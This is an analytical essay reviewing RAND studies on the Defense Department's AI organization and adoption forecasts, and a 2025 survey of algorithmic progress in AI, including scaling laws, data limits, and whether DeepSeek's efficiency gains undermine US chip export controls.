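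They also assumed that DoD should use AI widely, so the study can't show that it should. Shanahan's office told them to leave out ethics because an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, was already drafting principles. The division of labor was reasonable, but it separated technical and moral questions that belong together, since both bear on how reliable a weapon must be before a commander may use it.

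### Reactions and the fate of the JAIC

Reporters focused on the organizational findings. Inside Cybersecurity's *New RAND report on AI points to shortcomings in Pentagon's strategy, organization* led with the missing metrics and the JAIC's lack of authority. Tadjdeh quoted the overall verdict that DoD had problems in every dimension in *Defense Department's AI Posture 'Challenged'*. Tarraf also emphasized safety, telling FedScoop in *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* that many applications were "not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems." Shanahan had been more hopeful a few months earlier, predicting that 2020 would be a breakout year. DoD requested $268 million for the JAIC's fiscal 2020 budget, up from its initial $93 million.

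Congress soon strengthened the JAIC through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which had it report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and let it award some contracts itself. The act did not give the JAIC control of the services' AI budgets. Other advisers, including a national commission on AI, had also wanted a more senior position for the JAIC, so the change can't be credited to RAND alone.

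The researchers had expected the JAIC to last ten years or more and to close once AI had spread throughout DoD. Instead, it lasted less than four years before DoD merged it in 2022 with the chief data officer's organization and the Defense Digital Service, a group of software specialists, to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The merger put data and AI under one leader, which fit the team's argument that data was holding back AI. The new office also reported to the Deputy Secretary at first, but in August 2025 DoD moved it one level down, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

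The other recommendations had mixed results. In 2021, the Deputy Secretary ordered DoD's components to share data widely and treat them as the whole department's, much as the team had advised. Progress on talent was slower. At the end of 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DoD still had not formally defined its AI workforce. On testing, DoD went against the advice in at least one respect when it cut the staff of its operational testing office, one of the JAIC's intended partners in this work, by about half in May 2025.

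Coordination also remained a problem in some fields. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) found that generative AI, which produces text and images, could dramatically improve analysis and planning in the units that try to influence foreign audiences. It also found that these units lacked substantial investment and a unified effort.

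### How the forecast has held up

The team expected wide use of enterprise AI by about 2024, mission-support AI between 2024 and 2029, and operational AI after 2029. Wide use of enterprise AI came a little late. The services were experimenting with chatbots by 2024, but DoD did not open a common platform, GenAI.mil, to its roughly three million military, civilian and contract personnel until December 2025, and access alone did not mean that the department had changed how it works.

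Mission-support AI did better than its middle position in the forecast might suggest. By May 2025, Maven's software had more than 20,000 users, and DoD had raised the ceiling on its main contract to about $1.3 billion. The software was widely used before the department had a common chatbot, which fits the interviewee's remark about red tape.

By the team's four factors, a later use of Maven was also closer to operational AI than the video analysis the team had described in 2019. In February 2024, US forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking the results. The software was still recognizing objects in images, but there was less time to correct errors, and their consequences were more serious.

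Weapons that make more of their own decisions have taken longer, as the team expected. One of the team's examples of operational AI was Skyborg, an Air Force project to develop software for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones. Its successor program flew its first two prototypes in 2025, and the Air Force planned to have aircraft ready for combat by the end of the decade. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the radio link. That came sooner than the timetable for DoD, but it fits the exception for cases where an unreliable system is better than none.

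The evidence through 2026 supports the prediction that most operational AI would come last, but not the prediction of a wide gap between enterprise and mission-support AI. It is too early to confirm the estimate of more than ten years. DoD's priorities have also shifted toward combat. The team had advised the JAIC to concentrate on enterprise AI first, but DoD's January 2026 AI strategy named seven leading projects: three for warfighting, two for intelligence and two for enterprise work.

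In 2019, the team described deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, as "somewhat artisanal," meaning that developers had to build a system for each task and train it on many labeled examples. Large language models learn mostly from unlabeled text, and one model can handle many tasks. This weakens one reason for expecting slow progress, although the team had warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict. Even with better models, it is still hard to test a system against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Researchers are also still in the early stages of working out how much AI will change combat once it is in wide use, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which introduces a later RAND report on the subject.

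## A survey of the literature: the 2025 projections of progress in AI algorithms

Six years after the DoD assessment, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) tried to predict where advances in AI would come from. Their report, *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, covers the likely direction and speed of improvements in AI algorithms and the signs of progress policymakers could look for.

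Carter Price, the first author, works largely on public finance. RAND's *Carter C. Price* page lists his publications, which include tools for mapping the federal budget and the tax code, and a 2025 study of federal revenue when AI replaces labor. Alkire is the second author and Mohammad Ahmadi the third. The names are not in alphabetical order, so Price presumably led the survey.

The three authors based their projections on the history of algorithms in numerical analysis (the study of how to compute approximate answers to mathematical problems), operations research and computer science. They used these older fields to work out how new algorithms arise and what should count as an improvement.

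### What counts as an improvement

Algorithmic improvement was easy to measure in Alkire's doctoral research because correct solvers find the same optimum, so the faster one is better. No two language models give exactly the same answers, so researchers choose a test and compare how much computation each method needs to reach a given score. The rate of progress they find may depend on the test.

Whether one method improves on another also depends on the size of the problem. Suppose one method takes n² operations and another takes 100n. When n is 10, the first needs 100 operations and the second 1,000. When n is 10,000, the first needs 100 million and the second only a million. The second method is an improvement only when n is greater than 100.

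Algorithms have improved at uneven rates. MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve* describes a database in which researchers tracked the guaranteed speed of algorithm families in solving their problems. For large problems, 43 percent of the families improved at least as fast each year as computer hardware did under Moore's Law, and 14 percent improved much faster, but more than half improved more slowly. This history makes it risky to assume that AI algorithms will keep improving at any particular rate.

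### How algorithms improve

Many algorithms start with a rough answer and refine it, so the total computation is the number of iterations multiplied by the computation in each. One way to improve such an algorithm is to use fewer iterations. For example, finding the square root of 2 to ten decimal places takes about 33 steps if one starts with the range from 1 to 2 and keeps halving it. Newton's method, which uses the slope of a curve to choose the next guess, takes four.

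Other improvements reduce the computation needed for each iteration, as Alkire's custom solver did. One way to do this is random sampling. A developer with a million training examples can measure a model's error on a random thousand before each adjustment, which takes a thousandth of the work of using them all. Each adjustment is then slightly off, but the inaccuracies tend to cancel out over many steps.

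Lower precision also makes computation more efficient, because an 8-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number and chips can process more 8-bit numbers at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the training of its V3 model, released in December 2024.

A third way is to exploit sparsity by skipping the parts of a calculation that contribute nothing. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's collection of examples, includes the inversion of an n-by-n matrix that consists mostly of zeros. Ignoring the zeros reduces the work from about n³ operations to roughly n. According to the collection, this makes it possible to handle a company's entire database rather than about a thousand items. Some language models apply a related idea by using only part of the network at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training)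 but uses about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

Developers can also change the problem they give the computer. They can choose or create data from which a model learns more per example. They can change the objective, for example by rewarding a model for solving problems correctly as well as for predicting the next word. Or they can change the architecture, the way the network arranges its computations. The transformer, which most large language models use, processes all the words of a training passage at once, whereas many earlier networks processed them one at a time. In its standard form, it compares every token (a word or part of a word) with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

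### Why data and architecture matter most

Price and colleagues identified two channels that could have a large effect. One is generating synthetic data or pruning existing data to make data sets better suited to training. The other is finding algorithms that need less computation than transformers or accomplish more in each iteration.

Some of the other methods will probably yield less. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts memory use by a factor of four, but a developer can do that only once, and few bits are left to remove. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on where the gains in language models come from, makes a similar point about optimizations for a particular model size and set of chips. Engineers always have more of this work to do because the models and chips keep changing, but the gains from each round are limited.

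Data can become a limit for a different reason. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a formula to the results of training many transformers. With rounded constants, it is

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is about 1.94. Making the model ten times larger with the same data lowers the loss to 1.89. No larger model can get below about 1.85 with that data, because the last term doesn't shrink. A developer who runs out of data therefore gets less and less from building larger models.

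The constants describe the architecture and the text that the researchers tested. More data would raise D, while better data or a more efficient architecture could change the constants. A model trained on synthetic data, however, can learn the mistakes of the model that generated the data. Developers can filter out many of these in programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof. Mistakes in a historical essay or a legal opinion are harder to filter out, so synthetic data may help more in some subjects than in others.

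### The three futures

Price and colleagues described three futures, which depend on whether developers find more data and whether algorithms can make good use of them. If data run short, models can't keep scaling efficiently, and small, focused AI systems could dominate the market. If data are plentiful but new algorithms don't gain much from them, developers may keep working on large models, but small systems would still probably dominate. If data are plentiful and algorithms use them more efficiently, ever-larger models would be a significant factor in AI research in the near term.

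In the fourth combination, algorithms improve but data remain scarce. The authors' general rule is that if only algorithms or only data progress, small models would predominate, with some roles for large ones.

| | Algorithms don't use data more efficiently | Algorithms use data more efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Data are scarce | Small, focused systems dominate | Small models predominate; large ones have some roles |
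| Data are plentiful | Work on large models continues, but small ones dominate | Ever-larger models are a significant factor |

A large model costs more to train than a small one and, other things being equal, more each time someone uses it. Customers will pay the difference only if the large model does something useful that a small one can't. Whether it does also affects who can compete, since many companies can afford to build small models but few can afford the largest.

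### How the futures compare with events

General-purpose models have kept improving, which is evidence against the future in which a shortage of data leaves the market to small, focused systems. In a September 2026 comparison on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, while Fable 5.1 led it on software engineering by 167 to 164. General-purpose models were thus competing for first place even in specialized subjects, where a focused system might have had an advantage.

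These scores don't show that the models are getting larger, because a company can also raise a score by improving its data or by letting the same model work longer on each problem. OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't publish the number of parameters in their leading models, so outsiders can't easily tell how a company raised its score.

It is also hard to separate progress on data from progress on algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separates optimizations from data improvements, which include data that companies buy from human experts and distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The essay puts reinforcement learning in a third category, for important changes that can't really be expressed as gains in efficiency. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and the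 developer trains the model to favor the attempts that succeeded. This is a new training method, but the successful attempts are also a kind of synthetic data, so it could count as progress on either algorithms or data.

Widespread use of small models wouldn't show which of the three futures had arrived either. Small models dominate in two of them, so their use couldn't distinguish a shortage of data from a failure of algorithms. It might even be consistent with the third, in which large models matter most, because developers often make small models by distilling large ones. A company could train one very large model, serve most of its customers with smaller versions and still depend on the large one for every improvement. Whether small models dominate would then depend on whether one counts users, revenue or influence on research.

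"Small" is also not a simple category. V3 is large by its total of 671 billion parameters, but it does about as much computation per token as a model one-eighteenth its size. An architecture like this weakens the link between a model's size and its running cost, and the contrast between large and small models partly depends on that link.

The evidence through 2026 is therefore more consistent with the future in which both data and algorithms advance than with the one in which data run short. It is weaker evidence for or against the middle case, in which large models continue but small ones have most of the market.

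### Do better algorithms defeat chip export controls?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. If better algorithms let Chinese companies do the same work with fewer or weaker chips, the restrictions will accomplish less. This argument attracted a lot of attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower reported cost.

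According to RAND's newsletter summary, *What DeepSeek Means for AI Competition* (2025), Price and Alkire argued in a commentary that the restrictions had pushed companies like DeepSeek to optimize, which made their models cheaper to train and run. They also thought the competition was "far from over". RAND lists the security and policy implications of AI among Alkire's research subjects, but he appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, safety or governance in his name alone.

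*DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, by John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion. It mentions better memory management and synthetic data as optimizations that the controls appear to have forced on DeepSeek. This is plausible but hard to prove, because any company wants lower costs and DeepSeek might have pursued some of the same improvements even with unlimited chips.

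An example shows how much time better algorithms could save. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary in favor of keeping the American lead in computing power, estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has halved about every eight months over 12 years. Suppose a leading developer achieves some result today, and a rival has one-eighth as much computation. The rival needs three halvings, or 24 months. More generally, if the halving time is h and the leader has R times as much computation, the delay is

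delay = h × log₂(R)

The table shows both developers over time, on the assumption that they get the same improvements and neither buys more chips. The last two columns measure computation by what it can accomplish with the methods available in month 0.

| Month | Computation needed for the original result | Rival's effective computation | Leader's effective computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
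| 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 24 | 1/8 | 1 | 8 |

After 24 months the rival can match the original result, but the leader is still ahead by a factor of eight. The controls still work if their purpose was to keep the rival behind, but better algorithms have defeated them if it was to keep that capability from the rival permanently.

The eight-month estimate deserves some caution. The total reduction RAND gives, 262,000-fold, appears to be the same rate extended over 12 years (18 halvings, or 2¹⁸) rather than a separate measurement. A better check is RAND's example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Six halvings in four years would reduce the computation 64-fold, and hardware performance per dollar doubling every two years would reduce the cost by another factor of four. Together they would bring $1,000 down to about $4, close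 to the actual $5.

Language models may not follow the same rate. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year. The rival in the example would need about 23 months at the top of that range and a little over five years at the bottom. The delay would also be longer if an improvement helped mainly at large scale, because the leader would benefit more than the rival.

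Growth in hardware would instead shorten the lead. The interim safety report estimates that the computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If both developers add chips at that rate, and algorithms improve as RAND estimates, the rival would match the original result in about ten months. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 128 times as much computation as the rival. Controls that only preserve an eightfold gap would therefore give a much shorter lead than controls that stop the rival's supply from growing.

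### The leader's advantage and the role of distillation

Several replies to the DeepSeek argument start from the fact that the leader can use the new methods too. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* calls it misleading to conclude that computing power now matters less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that better algorithms will allow more companies to train powerful models, but that the same efficiencies will go into the next generation of computation-heavy models. This reply works only if extra computation keeps producing useful gains. In the futures where small models dominate, a leader with eight times as many chips might gain little from the extra chips.

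DeepSeek's progress may also have been less surprising than it looked. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's view that R1 followed the same trend as other companies' models. The dates partly support this. V3 matched GPT-4's performance about 21 months after GPT-4's release, and if the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer would by then need only about one-sixth as much. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls, so he was not neutral, but this part of his argument doesn't depend on his motives.

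Distillation is another possible explanation for the catching up. A rival that trains on answers from the leader's model gets some of the benefit of the leader's computation without having to repeat it, so the rival's own training run will look efficient even if its algorithms are ordinary. In a July 2025 white paper, the National Security Data and Policy Institute (2025) named distillation as one of four foundations of DeepSeek's success, along with acquiring chips, coordinating large computing clusters and optimizing software. DeepSeek's parent company already had 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2020, before the controls, and DeepSeek later acquired an unknown number more.

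DeepSeek's low training cost had four causes, so it doesn't measure how much of the saving came from algorithms. The well-known figure of $5.6 million covers slightly under three million hours of chip time and excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Distinguishing the causes matters for policy because limits on chip sales do little to prevent distillation. A government or company worried about distillation would have to restrict access to the models' answers.

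Chips also affect how many people can use a model once it is built. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that the low price of V4, a later DeepSeek model, matters little for now because DeepSeek lacks the computing power to serve large numbers of customers. It attributes a seven-month lead partly to American controls, and predicts a lead of years if the United States closes the loopholes for chips, models and chipmaking tools. The seven-month lead doesn't show how well the controls work, since nobody can observe how large it would have been without them.

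*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND economic study, reaches a more limited conclusion, that controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but may not contain them permanently. It also concludes that controls can weaken even when the policy stays the same. They have the most effect on actors close to deciding whether to acquire a capability, because a higher cost may change that decision. In the long run, Sytsma expects control over the models themselves to matter less than control over whatever turns their capabilities into harm.
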